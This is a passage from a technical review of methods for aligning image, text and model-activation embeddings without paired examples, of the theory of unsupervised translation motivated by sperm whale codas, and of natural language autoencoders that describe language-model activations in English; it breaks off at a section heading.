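The program can use the paired centres to describe texts from both spaces in the same way, by their similarity to each centre. Dar compares this to locating a point on a map by its distance from known places. The program repeats the clustering and pairing many times and joins the descriptions, so that a few badly paired centres do little harm. It then matches each vector from the first space with the average of its nearest neighbours in the second. It uses an average because the second space usually has no exact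 counterpart. For example, one collection may contain "I love your dog" and the other only similar sentences. A Procrustes step uses these rough pairs to fit a mapping between the spaces, and further rounds of matching and fitting refine it.

Dar's method needs about 60,000 vectors instead of two million and runs on an ordinary processor. In the comparison by Schnaus and colleagues, it averaged a FOSCTTM of 0.0003 on Natural Questions. This result is better evidence for the stronger Platonic hypothesis than vec2vec's results, because Dar's method uses a near-rotation, which can't bend one space to fit another, so the spaces must already have had almost the same shape.

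### Matching image classes with their names

Text embedding models have much in common, including a training objective that gives similar texts similar vectors. A vision model such as DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, shares much less with a language model. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested whether geometry alone could still match image vectors to text vectors.

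They averaged the image vectors of each class, such as all photographs of cats, and the text vectors of several phrases naming each class. The program received the two sets of averages in unknown order. Let Xᵢⱼ be the similarity between image classes i and j, and Yₖₗ the similarity between names k and l. The task is to find the pairing π that minimises

Σ (Xᵢⱼ − Yπ(i)π(j))²

over all i and j. This is a quadratic assignment problem. It is hard because the cost of pairing one class with a name depends on how the program pairs all the others, and ten classes already allow 3.6 million pairings.

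Three classes with invented similarities show how small the decisive differences can be. Suppose image classes 1 and 2 have similarity 0.8, 1 and 3 have 0.3, and 2 and 3 have 0.2. In the text space, "cat" and "dog" have similarity 0.7, "cat" and "airplane" 0.2, and "dog" and "airplane" 0.1. Pairing the classes with "cat", "dog" and "airplane" in that order gives a sum of squared differences of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03, counting each pair of classes once. Swapping "cat" and "dog" gives 0.01 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.05. Both pairings match the airplane correctly, but only the slightly greater similarity of cats to airplanes distinguishes cats from dogs. If cats and dogs were equally similar to airplanes in either space, the two sums would be equal.

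On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, DINOv2 reached 80% correct pairings with one language model, where chance is 10%. On a related set with higher-resolution images, it reached 100% with a different language model. Accuracy fell with more classes. The program could still match some sets of up to about 40 classes well, but Schnaus and colleagues had used the true pairing to select the sets whose similarities agreed best, which someone with an unknown code couldn't do.

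A low mismatch score didn't guarantee correct pairings. In one test with ten classes, random pairings had an average score of 1.81 and the best possible pairing scored 0.32. A common approximate algorithm reached 0.55, but only 38% of its pairings were correct. Schnaus and colleagues' program always found the best pairing in this test, and that pairing was always correct.

The averages also depend on human knowledge, since someone had to sort the photographs into classes. In a last experiment, Schnaus and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the photographs instead, and the program matched the clusters with the ten class names. It labelled 51.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly with the better of two language models and 37.3% with the other.

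### GeoWarP step by step

Class names are a short list that someone chose to fit the images. GeoWarP, which Schnaus and colleagues published in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, aligns a large collection of photographs with a large collection of captions of other photographs. No image in the training data has its own caption there. The program shifts each set of vectors so that its average is zero and rescales every vector to length 1. It then looks for an orthogonal map W from the image space to the text space:

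1. Draw 10,000 images and 10,000 captions at random, and group each into 30 clusters. Let A be the matrix whose rows are the image cluster centres, and B the same for captions.
2. Find the pairing of image clusters with caption clusters that makes their similarities agree best. This is a quadratic assignment problem like the one for class names, but with cluster centres in place of class averages.
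3. Repeat the first two steps 30 times with new samples. Let P be the pairing found in each repetition, written as a matrix that reorders the rows of B. Average the products AᵀPB, divided by 30 for the number of clusters, to get a matrix M.
4. Give every image x and caption y the score xMyᵀ. In blocks of 10,000, match each image with a different caption so that the total score is as high as possible.
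5. Treat these matches as if they were true pairs, and calculate W from them with the Procrustes formula.
6. Draw new batches of 10,000 images and captions, match them one to one using the current W, and recalculate W from the matches. Do this 100 times.

The score in step 4 multiplies the image's similarity to each image cluster by the caption's similarity to the paired caption cluster, and averages the products. A photograph of a giraffe on grassland is close to some image clusters and far from others, and it scores highly with captions that have the same pattern of closeness to the paired caption clusters. A few hundred rough cluster pairings therefore give a match for every image. The matches can't be exact, because the right captions are missing, but a caption about another giraffe is good enough for calculating a rotation.

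Steps 5 and 6 alone would not work, because each needs the other's result, and alternating between them from a random start usually settles on a wrong map. The quality of the cluster pairing mattered most. Schnaus and colleagues left out the refinement in step 6 and compared starting methods on two text models. Methods that directly match individual vectors scored between 0.46 and 0.53 on FOSCTTM, which is about chance. Pairing clusters scored 0.07 to 0.08 with Dar's simpler solver and 0.000 with GeoWarP's stronger one.

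Schnaus and colleagues then tested 21 combinations of vision and language models on MSCOCO, the set of photographs that Levy and colleagues' agents had described. GeoWarP's average FOSCTTM (the fraction of samples closer than the true match) was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, while vec2vec was generally close to chance. CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with captions, scored 0.0006. Given 10,000 captions for a photograph, GeoWarP would on average rank about 1,540 wrong captions above the right one, and CLIP would rank about 6 above it.

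GeoWarP mostly recovers the general subject. Mapping photographs into the text space and picking the nearest class name averaged 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Using paragraph-long captions from a different dataset raised the average matching error (FOSCTTM) to 0.236, and most of the increase came from one way of computing the text vectors. This result is encouraging after the failures of unsupervised machine translation on mismatched text, although both datasets consist of people's descriptions of everyday photographs. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that much text on the web doesn't describe visual scenes and may share less structure with images.

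A few true pairs also improve the map considerably. For one combination of models, GeoWarP's error with up to 20 pairs was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competing method. Competing methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's performance with none, except for one that never matched it.

### What predicts success

Schnaus and colleagues tried several measures of how similarly two models arrange the same items, and all of them strongly predicted how well GeoWarP works. One of these measures is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Take a list of items, embed them with both models, and subtract each model's average vector. Let K be the table of dot products between all items in the first space, and L the same table for the second. Then

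CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional, and rotating either space doesn't change it. For example, suppose each vector is a single number, and three items are at −1, 0 and 1 in the first space. CKA is 1 if they have the same positions in the second space, and 0.25 if they are at 0, −1 and 1.

Schnaus and colleagues compared CKA with FOSCTTM for pairs of data types from seven scientific fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy. CKA explained 69% of the variation in how well GeoWarP aligned them. It also predicted which vision and language models would align well.

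A high CKA doesn't guarantee a unique translation. If the three items are at 1, 0 and −1 in the second space, CKA is again 1, but the arrangement is symmetrical, so a program without pairs can't distinguish the two ends. Calculating CKA also requires knowing which item in one space corresponds to which in the other. For a code without paired examples, CKA can therefore be used only afterwards, to explain why a translation failed. According to Schnaus and colleagues, finding a prediction score that needs no pairs is an open problem.

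### Pooling several models

Many of GeoWarP's maps are poor, which its average does not show. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran it on 21 combinations of vision and text models, with five random starts each. They counted 68 of the 105 runs as failures because their FOSCTTM exceeded 0.05.

Their own method, ConsensusAlign, uses information available without image-text pairs. When seven vision models process the same photographs, researchers know which vectors belong to the same photograph. ConsensusAlign joins the seven vectors for each photograph into one long vector and compresses it to 768 numbers. It does the same with three text models and a set of captions. GeoWarP's procedure then finds a single orthogonal map C, called the bridge, between the two pooled spaces.

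The Procrustes formula can also calculate a map from each model into its own pool, using known correspondences. If Q takes a vision model's vectors into the image pool and R takes a text model's vectors into the text pool, the map between those two models is W = QCRᵀ. One search is therefore enough for all 21 combinations, and it takes about as long as one run of GeoWarP.

| Method | Average FOSCTTM | Failed runs (of 105) | Accuracy on ten image datasets (%) |
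|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 | 3.2 |
| mini-vec2vec | 0.230 | 102 | 6.2 |
| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 | 10.9 |
| ConsensusAlign | 0.010 | 0 | 19.6 |
| Orthogonal map from 41,391 true pairs | 0.004 | 0 | 24.7 |

Pooling helps because it makes the two geometries more alike. Before compression, a pool's similarity table is the average of its members' tables. Averaging keeps what the vision models have in common and partly cancels the peculiarities of single models. CKA between the pooled spaces was 0.73, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for individual pairs of models.

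Adding more models doesn't always improve the alignment. Two versions of the vision model MAE arranged images differently from the rest, and including them could make the whole alignment fail. Yin and colleagues prevented this by giving less weight to models whose similarity tables differ from the others in the same pool. Even then, a large mixed collection did slightly worse than the original ten models.

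The method also worked between human languages. Using five models for each language and separate sets of 30,000 sentences from TED talks, it ranked the correct Chinese sentence first for 89.5% of English sentences. A map fitted to true pairs did so for 92.9%.

Pooling requires running several models on the same inputs, so someone who has only a stolen set of vectors from one unknown model can't use it for those vectors. Researchers studying a model they can run can use pooling, because they have the inputs and can give them to other models too.

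### Checking a map without pairs

The matching objective in GeoWarP is the average similarity between each mapped image and the caption the program assigns to it. It measures whether every image has a caption nearby, but not whether that caption describes the image. With thousands of captions to choose from and a rotation in hundreds of dimensions, many images can end up close to captions about something else.

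Yin and colleagues compared GeoWarP's failed maps with the better maps from ConsensusAlign and found two kinds of failure. In 48 cases, the failed map was poor but clearly better than chance. The better map had the higher objective value in 44 of these, so the search had missed a better solution. Another 17 failed maps were close to chance, and the better map had the higher objective value in only two of these cases. In the other 15, a longer search for the highest objective value would not have helped, because the objective scored the wrong matches higher.

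This is worse than the ambiguity between rain and snow, where the right and wrong dictionaries fitted equally well. It can happen when two spaces are similar overall but differ in detail, so that a wrong rotation brings the two clouds closer together than the right one.

As an alternative, Yin and colleagues check whether other models support the same matches. To test a map between one vision model and one text model, they take the 12 maps between the other six vision models and the other two text models, which come from separate runs of GeoWarP. They average these maps' scores for a batch of 5,000 images and 5,000 captions and find the best one-to-one matching. The agreement score is the share of images for which the tested map gives the same caption as this matching. Two unrelated matchings would agree on about one image in 5,000.

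The agreement score is based on the idea that correct maps resemble each other, while wrong ones are usually wrong in different ways. Yin and colleagues tested it on 161 maps, 124 of which had failed. The score ranked a randomly chosen successful map above a randomly chosen failed one with a probability of 0.974, compared with 0.873 for the matching objective.

Agreement is more reliable for ranking maps than for deciding whether a single map is good. Yin and colleagues chose an agreement cutoff using MSCOCO, where they knew the true pairs. The cutoff correctly separated good from bad maps between English and Chinese, but it rejected 13 of 20 good maps on a mixture of three other caption datasets. Agreement could also be high because the models share a mistake, for example if they all learned from similar data.

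The check did detect complete failures of alignment, where agreement between models stayed close to the random level. ConsensusAlign scored 0.51 on FOSCTTM for radiology images with captions and 0.52 for molecules with descriptions, no better than chance. Maps fitted to true pairs scored 0.15 and 0.06, so rotations existed that matched the two sides much better. But these maps had a lower matching objective than the maps ConsensusAlign found.

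### How finely images and text agree

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, give the most detailed evidence that image and text models arrange items only roughly alike. They examined mutual nearest neighbours, the measure used to support the original Platonic hypothesis. For each captioned image in a collection, one list contains the ten images closest to it, and another contains the ten captions closest to its caption. The score is the share of items that appear in both lists, averaged over the collection.

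Huh and colleagues had used 1,024 captioned images. In such a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car, so it appears in both models' lists. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A car's nearest neighbours in the vision model could now be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model could be captions about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in equally large collections, so having more items to choose from doesn't fully explain the drop. The score for images and text stayed stable when the lists grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1%, which shows that the models share broad neighbourhoods but not the closest neighbours within them.

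Koepke and colleagues had a language model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions improved agreement between image and text models only up to 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the few directions in which the vectors vary most, this agreement reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between different vision models. It reached only 51% to 58% on a measure that compares the full ranking of distances between items. CKA and GeoWarP both depend mainly on broad structure, which may be why CKA predicts GeoWarP's success so well.

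Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, raise another problem with the measurements. CKA tends to be higher for models whose vectors have more dimensions, even if the vectors are random, and taking the best score over all pairs of layers favours models with more layers. To correct for this, they shuffle the items in one space many times and recalculate the score each time. If s is the raw score and τ is the value that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.30 with τ = 0.25 becomes about 0.07.

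After this correction, CKA between vision and language models no longer rose systematically as the models grew. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

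One paper finds agreement between neighbours and the other finds that it disappears, apparently because they define neighbours with different strictness. Gröger and colleagues looked at the nearest 10 of 1,024 items, or about 1%. Koepke and colleagues count this as coarse structure, and their own score for the nearest 1% was stable too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the dispute to criteria of different strictness. It argues that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement by the strictest criterion, while the evidence for it comes from one of the weakest.

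It is less clear whether agreement will keep improving with better models. Koepke and colleagues measured language models' ability with reasoning tests and found that agreement levelled off for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that agreement keeps rising if the captions are informative enough, although it remains far below the agreement between models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) found that language models differ in how much a caption's wording affects their vectors, and that correcting for this changes which ones appear to agree best with vision models.

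Given 10,000 captions, ConsensusAlign ranks about 99 wrong ones ahead of the right one. An orthogonal map fitted to true pairs ranks about 36 ahead, and CLIP, whose image and text networks were trained together, ranks about 6 ahead. Most of the gap between ConsensusAlign and CLIP therefore comes from not knowing the pairs, which suggests that a better search could remove much of it. But even when the pairs are known, no rotation found so far aligns independently trained spaces in detail.

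## Whale communication and the theory of when translation is possible

Levy and colleagues had captions of the same photographs that their agents were describing, and GeoWarP used captions of similar ones. Nothing comparable exists for sperm whales, which communicate in short rhythmic series of clicks called codas. According to Maier's *Listening to the Deep* (2026), biologists have catalogued about 22 types of coda, two of which make up about two-thirds of recordings, but nobody knows what any of them means. No one speaks both languages, whales and people have few topics in common, and codas may not contain anything like words.

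Project CETI, a nonprofit that studies whales off Dominica, aims to translate their communication with machine learning. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), researchers connected with the project, calculate how much data and common ground a translator would need in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. To their knowledge, the paper is the first theoretical treatment of translation without paired text.

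### Choosing the most plausible translator

To define a correct translation, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both English and sperm whale. Her translations are correct by definition, and a translator's error is the share of whale texts that it translates differently than she does. She is used only to define error, so she doesn't have to exist.

The program starts with a set Θ of candidate translators. Each candidate θ turns any whale text x into an English text f_θ(x). The program also has a prior ρ, which assigns every English text y a probability ρ(y) according to how plausible it is as a translation of something a whale might say. Given whale texts x₁, …, x_m, the program chooses the candidate that minimises

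Σ log [1 / ρ(f_θ(xᵢ))]

This method, called maximum likelihood, selects the candidate whose translations are the most plausible taken together, because every implausible translation adds a large number to the sum.

A language model can supply the prior. In 2022, GPT-3 assigned "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" about 13 times the probability of "I just ate a giant squid". When the words "A sperm whale said:" came first, it assigned the squid sentence more than 5,000 times the probability of the cheeseburger sentence.

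Most earlier methods looked for a translation whose overall statistics matched a collection of English text. Here, translations only have to be plausible, and they can leave most of English unused. This matters because English text covers topics that whales don't communicate about, such as smartphones, and statistical matching had already failed between United Nations documents and web pages.

Checking plausibility can expose even a consistent mistranslation, because a translator that always gets a word wrong will eventually contradict some fact about the world. Suppose a whale mentions a reef in one paragraph and sea turtles at the reef in the next. If the translator writes "ocean basin" for "reef" in only the first paragraph, the two paragraphs no longer fit together. If it makes the same mistake in both, they fit, but GPT-3 still assigned this version about a thousandth of the probability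 of the correct one, presumably because turtles don't live at the bottom of the deep ocean.

### The Welsh food chain

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a small puzzle. The English collection has four sentences: sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals). The Welsh collection has three: "bwytaodd siarc eog", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc siarc".

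Every Welsh sentence contains "bwytaodd", just as every English one contains "eat". One Welsh sentence contains "siarc" twice, and "shark" is the only animal name that appears twice in one English sentence. The other animal that appears with "siarc" is "eog", so "eog" must mean "salmon". "Bennog" appears with "eog", so it must mean "herring". The reasoning would work just as well if "siarc" didn't look like "shark".

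There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to match three Welsh animals with four English ones, and only this one turns all three Welsh sentences into sentences from the English collection. The puzzle also determines the word order. If the eater came last in Welsh, "bwytaodd siarc eog" would mean that some other animal eats sharks, but none does. However, a reader can't tell from the sentences that "bwytaodd" is in the past tense.

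Small changes make the puzzle ambiguous. If "bwytaodd siarc siarc" is missing, the Welsh sentences describe a chain of three animals, while the English ones describe a chain of four. Even if the translator knows the word order, "siarc" could mean either sharks or salmon, and the other two Welsh animal words would then name the next two animals down the chain. Collecting more Welsh would resolve the ambiguity once the missing sentence turned up.

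More Welsh doesn't always help. Suppose that sharks eat sharks, salmon and herring, and that salmon and herring both eat mysidacea. In the Welsh sentences, "siarc" eats "siarc", "eog" and "bennog". Either "eog" or "bennog" could mean salmon and the other herring, because everything true of one fish is true of the other. A fact like "salmon eat herring" would distinguish them only if both collections contained it. If only the English collection did, both dictionaries would still turn every Welsh sentence into a true English one.

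### Common ground and complexity

The first theorem covers larger puzzles of this kind. Goldwasser and colleagues treat each language's knowledge as a graph, in which items such as animals are points and facts such as "sharks eat salmon" are arrows between them. The English graph has n items, and the source language covers r of them. Each possible English fact is true with probability p. Each possible fact in the source language is copied from English with probability α and otherwise redrawn at random, again with probability p of being true. The two languages therefore agree on everything when α = 1 and only by chance when α = 0.

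The program receives m random sentences from the source language and considers every way of matching the r source items with English ones. With at least 99% probability, the error of the translator it chooses is at most

O( log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m) )

where d is the average number of arrows leaving an item and O(·) allows for a constant factor. The paper's introduction defines d for the English graph, but the formal theorem uses pr, the average in the source graph. The formal version makes more sense, because facts that only English speakers know don't help, as with the salmon and herring.

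The two terms correspond to the two ambiguous puzzles. The first doesn't depend on m, so some error can remain even when the program has processed everything the source language contains. The second shrinks as m grows, because more sentences fill in missing facts.

The first term comes from comparing how often correct and incorrect translations are false in English. An incorrect translation is essentially a random English statement, which is false with probability q = 1 − p. A correct one is false with probability (1 − α)q, because the languages sometimes disagree. If p and α are both one half, these rates are 50% and 25%. The gap between the rates is proportional to α, so telling them apart takes a number of facts proportional to 1/α². The program must also choose among about nʳ dictionaries, which multiplies the number of facts it needs by r log n. The source graph contains only about pr²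 facts. Dividing the facts needed by the facts available gives the first term, log n / (α²pr).

If two source languages have the same number of items, but α is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second, the same guarantee requires four times as many facts per item in the second language and four times as many sentences for the program.

The theorem is less useful for predicting actual error rates, because the constants in its formal version are very large. With nine source items, ten English ones, p = ½ and perfect agreement, it guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 171, and an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway.

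### Ruling out nonsense

The second theorem assumes nothing about the structure of the source language. It relies on the fact that some texts make no sense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The model starts with |T| source texts, whose correct translations all belong to a larger set of English texts. Each English text is nonsense with probability α, and the nonsense is removed from both languages. Every remaining source text therefore has a plausible correct translation, but an incorrect translation may be nonsense.

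With at least 99% probability, the chosen translator's error is at most

O( ln |Θ| / (α min(m, |T|)) )

Here |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, so log₂ |Θ| is the number of bits needed to specify one of them. The smaller of m and |T| appears because a repeated text gives the program no new information.

The reasoning resembles Shannon's calculation for ciphers. A candidate that is wrong on a share e of texts produces nonsense for a share of at least about αe. The probability that it produces none on m texts is therefore at most about exp(−αem), and the expected number of such candidates that produce none is at most |Θ| exp(−αem). This bound falls to 1 at e = ln |Θ| / (αm), which matches the theorem when m is smaller than |T|. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some sets of candidates, no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

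Halving the common ground doubles the number of texts needed in this model but quadruples it in the graph model. This is because the correct translator here never produces nonsense, so a single nonsensical translation rules out a candidate. In the graph model, even correct translations are sometimes false, so the program has to compare how often each candidate's translations are false.

Both theorems imply that a complex language is easier to translate than a simple one. A complex language gives a wrong translator more ways to contradict something, provided the translator is simple to specify. The translator doesn't need to encode the fact that calves nurse from their mothers, for example, because that fact can stay in the prior.

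The second theorem depends heavily on the assumption that nonsense occurs at random. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a general result without this assumption. It shows that the program's error is at most that of the worst candidate in Θ that produces nonsense for no more than a share ln(|Θ|/δ)/m of texts, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Their example of such a candidate swaps "left" and "right" everywhere. If nonsense were random, this swap would soon produce some. But whales could presumably turn left at a reef as easily as right, so the swapped translations would still make sense. How well the method works therefore depends on how many such swaps real languages allow.

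### Simulations

Goldwasser and colleagues tested both models on artificial data. For the graph model, they used ten English words and tried every possible dictionary (3,628,800 for nine source words). Over 20 runs, errors fell as agreement between the graphs increased. In a second test, they fixed α at 0.5, gave the program every source sentence, and varied the number of source words from one to ten. Larger source languages led to fewer errors, as the theorem predicts.

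For the nonsense model, the researchers generated 100,000 random translators, tested them on up to 100 texts, and removed any that produced nonsense. Error was lower when a larger share of all texts was nonsense. If half are nonsense, each text tested eliminates about half of the remaining wrong translators, so about 17 texts eliminate nearly all of them. If only a tenth are nonsense, it takes about 110.

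These results confirm the mathematics, but they aren't evidence about whales, since the data came from the same models that the theorems assume. The theorems also don't account for computing time, and trying every dictionary would be impossible with even a hundred words. Programs that align word vectors often fail to find a good solution even when one exists, and the same could happen here.

### Would the assumptions hold for a network's code?

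The theorems assume that no two source texts have the same translation, so that one could recover the original from the English. This could hold for short messages made of a few symbols. It can't hold exactly for activations, which contain thousands of decimals, if the translations are short descriptions. Goldwasser and colleagues outline a version for translations that lose information, which minimises the average of

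−log ρ(f(x)) − (1/λ) log φ(x | f(x))

where φ is the probability that a back-translator recovers x from the English. A small λ demands nearly perfect recovery, while a very large one lets the program translate everything as "Hello". The second part is a reconstruction test, similar in purpose to the one in natural language autoencoders, and the first part rewards plausible English. But they don't prove a theorem about this version.

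The theorems also assume that the set of candidates contains the correct translator. Researchers could perhaps make the set large enough for a game with a known list of situations, but nobody knows whether every activation has a correct translation into ordinary English. If the set doesn't contain the correct translator, the program still returns the most plausible candidate and gives no warning.

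The assumption of random graphs is probably the least realistic. Large random graphs rarely contain two items with the same pattern of connections, but in real knowledge many items have nearly the same pattern. The word-vector program that translated "aunt" as "grandmother" had this problem. In the graph model, differences between the two sides are also random, so they tend to cancel out. Independently trained networks can differ systematically, and Yin and colleagues found wrong maps between images and text that scored higher than much better ones.

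Other features of the theory are more favourable to networks. Researchers can generate as many activations as they like, which makes the second term of the first theorem negligible. In both models, all source texts are equally common, so a program that used frequencies might do better than the theorems suggest. The prior could also be more specific, because researchers usually know what text the network was processing.

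### Testing a translator without reference translations

Researchers would also need a way to test a whale translator. Checking that its English sounds plausible isn't enough, because language models can write fluent English without understanding the source. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, give the example of an article about a disused railway line in Santali, a language spoken in India. GPT-3.5 translated it as an essay on tribal people and wild animals. When they had a model rate whole-article translations for plausibility alone, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-5, although many of GPT-4o-mini's translations had little to do with the originals.

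Their own test, ShufflEval, has the translator work on each segment without seeing the others. A judge compares the translated segments in their original order with a shuffled version and picks the one that reads more naturally. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the original order, so a translator that invents everything should score about 0.5. When GPT-3.5 translated the railway article paragraph by paragraph, it produced passages about forest fires, a revolt against the British and a thirsty crow, which make no more sense in one order than in another.

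To see whether ShufflEval measures quality, Paradise and colleagues tried it where English references were available. They used 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little text online, and 100 texts in ten alien languages invented by GPT-5. Up to fifteen language models translated each text. GPT-5 acted as the judge and compared the original order with ten shuffled ones, twice each to cancel out any preference for the first option. Separately, GPT-4 rated each translation against the reference. The table shows how strongly the two scores correlated:

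| Scores averaged by | Wikipedia articles | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Source language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For single Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54, so the test is better at comparing translators than at evaluating a single translation. Part of the noise comes from the references, because Wikipedia articles in different languages aren't translations of each other. The judge was reliable. Given the English references, it identified the original order 96% of the time for Wikipedia and 94% for the invented languages.

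The experiment doesn't show that anyone can produce a good translation without paired examples. For the invented languages, the translators received descriptions of the language and its speakers that were 67,000 to 88,000 characters long. No such description exists for sperm whales.

ShufflEval can also give misleading scores. Paradise and colleagues imagine a herd of cows that mostly repeat "I'm here. Where are you?" Even a perfect translation would score about 0.5, because the order hardly matters. If every segment began with a number, a translator that translated only the numbers correctly could get a perfect score. A translator that consistently swapped salmon and herring would usually pass too, since most conversations would make just as much sense.

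Paradise and colleagues also argue that passive listening can largely replace experiments such as playing recorded calls to whales, which can disturb them. They compare the two by a loss between 0 and 1, which measures how implausible the translations are given whatever the researchers observed. Suppose an observation costs a fraction ε of what an experiment costs, and the listeners spend 1/c of the experimenters' budget. If the experimenters learn b bits about the best translator from each of n experiments, then with 99% probability the listeners' loss is higher by at most

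√( εc (3b/2 + 10/n) )

With ε = 1/2400, c = 4, b = 1 and many experiments, this is 0.05. The result depends on experiments taking much more effort than listening. For a neural network, changing an input or an activation takes about as much effort as recording one, so ε is close to 1 and the bound exceeds 1, guaranteeing nothing. Experiments can also resolve ambiguities that listening can't. For example, showing a herring to a Welsh speaker would settle which fish is "bennog".

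### Whale research by 2026

According to the theory, translation is more feasible if codas form a complex system. Their types alone don't provide much complexity. If two types make up two-thirds of codas and the other 20 types make up the rest, a coda's type can carry at most about 3 bits. Any further information would have to come from finer details of the sound or from the sequence of codas.

There is some evidence for both. National Geographic's *When ships are nearby, sperm whales change their calls* (2026) reports that some codas have properties resembling human vowels. Yogev Israeli's *לא רק אותות בודדים* (2026) describes an analysis of thousands of Caribbean click sequences, which found that a whale's calls depend on up to ten earlier codas from another whale. If order matters this much, a test like ShufflEval has something to measure.

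Dividing whale exchanges into turns may be difficult, however. Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, reanalysed public recordings and found that 25.4% of neighbouring codas overlapped, compared with about 16% in artificially rearranged versions. Only 13.6% fitted the usual definition of turn-taking, in which a second whale starts within two seconds after the first one finishes, compared with 23.4% expected by chance. These figures assume that the whales were within about 750 metres of each other on average, because sound takes time to travel between them. If the figures are right, whales often call at the same time, and a translator can't treat their codas as alternating turns.

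A translator may also need to handle regional differences. Recordings from the Mediterranean suggest that the sperm whale population there is splitting into two groups with separate dialects (Simms, 2026, *'Weirdos of the sperm whale world' appear to be evolving 2 different dialects*).

Researchers have started to link codas to the situations in which whales produce them. *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, 2026) reports that several whales in the eastern Caribbean shortened the gaps between clicks and favoured one coda pattern over another when vessels were nearby. Belief matching requires this kind of grounding, but the finding doesn't yet provide a translation, because the favoured pattern might refer to ships, express alarm, or just be easier to hear over an engine.

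## Language model activations written out as English

A language model comes close to being fluent in both English and its own activations, because it computes the activations from text and then uses them to produce new text. Nobody has comparable fluency in English and sperm whale. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the model's fluency to build natural language autoencoders (NLAs) from copies of the model whose activations they wanted to translate.

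### Two networks and a round trip

An NLA is a reconstruction loop of the kind described in the first section. One network, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and another, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that description. Both start as copies of the target, the model under study, which stays unchanged. Each NLA works on a single layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the target.

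A language model normally takes in tokens, so the verbalizer needs a way to take in a vector. Its fixed prompt asks for a description of an activation and contains a placeholder token. The program rescales the activation to a fixed length, then replaces the placeholder's embedding with it. In the versions for openly available models, this length is much greater than a normal token embedding's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can use it. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, one token at a time.

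The reconstructor contains only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It receives the description inside a summarization prompt. The program multiplies the activation at the prompt's last token by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector to get the reconstruction.

Let h be an activation, z a description of it, and R(z) the reconstruction. Training tries to minimise the average of

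‖h − R(z)‖²

over activations from a large collection of text, all rescaled to length 1. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Suppose that always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5, while the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

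Each training step has three parts:

1. The program draws a batch of activations, and the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each.
2. The program adjusts the reconstructor so that its output for each description moves closer to the original activation. This is ordinary regression.
3. The program adjusts the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that led to better reconstructions.

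The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output consists of separate words. Andreas and colleagues could calculate how a small change in one number of an agent's message would affect the listener, but a word can't change slightly. The program therefore compares whole descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the first is 0.1 better than average and the last is 0.1 worse. The update makes the first description more likely and the last less likely. In practice, the reward is the negative logarithm of the error, which ranks the descriptions in the same order.

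A second term in the verbalizer's training keeps the text close to English. Before this stage, the verbalizer learns to write from example summaries. The program keeps a copy V₀ of the verbalizer from that moment and subtracts the penalty

β KL(V ‖ V₀)

from the reward, where V is the current verbalizer and β sets the strength of the penalty. If V₀ would choose a certain word 1% of the time and V chooses it 50% of the time, each use of that word adds ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 3.9 to the divergence. A string of tokens that makes no sense as English is therefore expensive, because V₀ would almost never write it. A fluent but false phrase can cost very little.

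### How much the method depends on pairs

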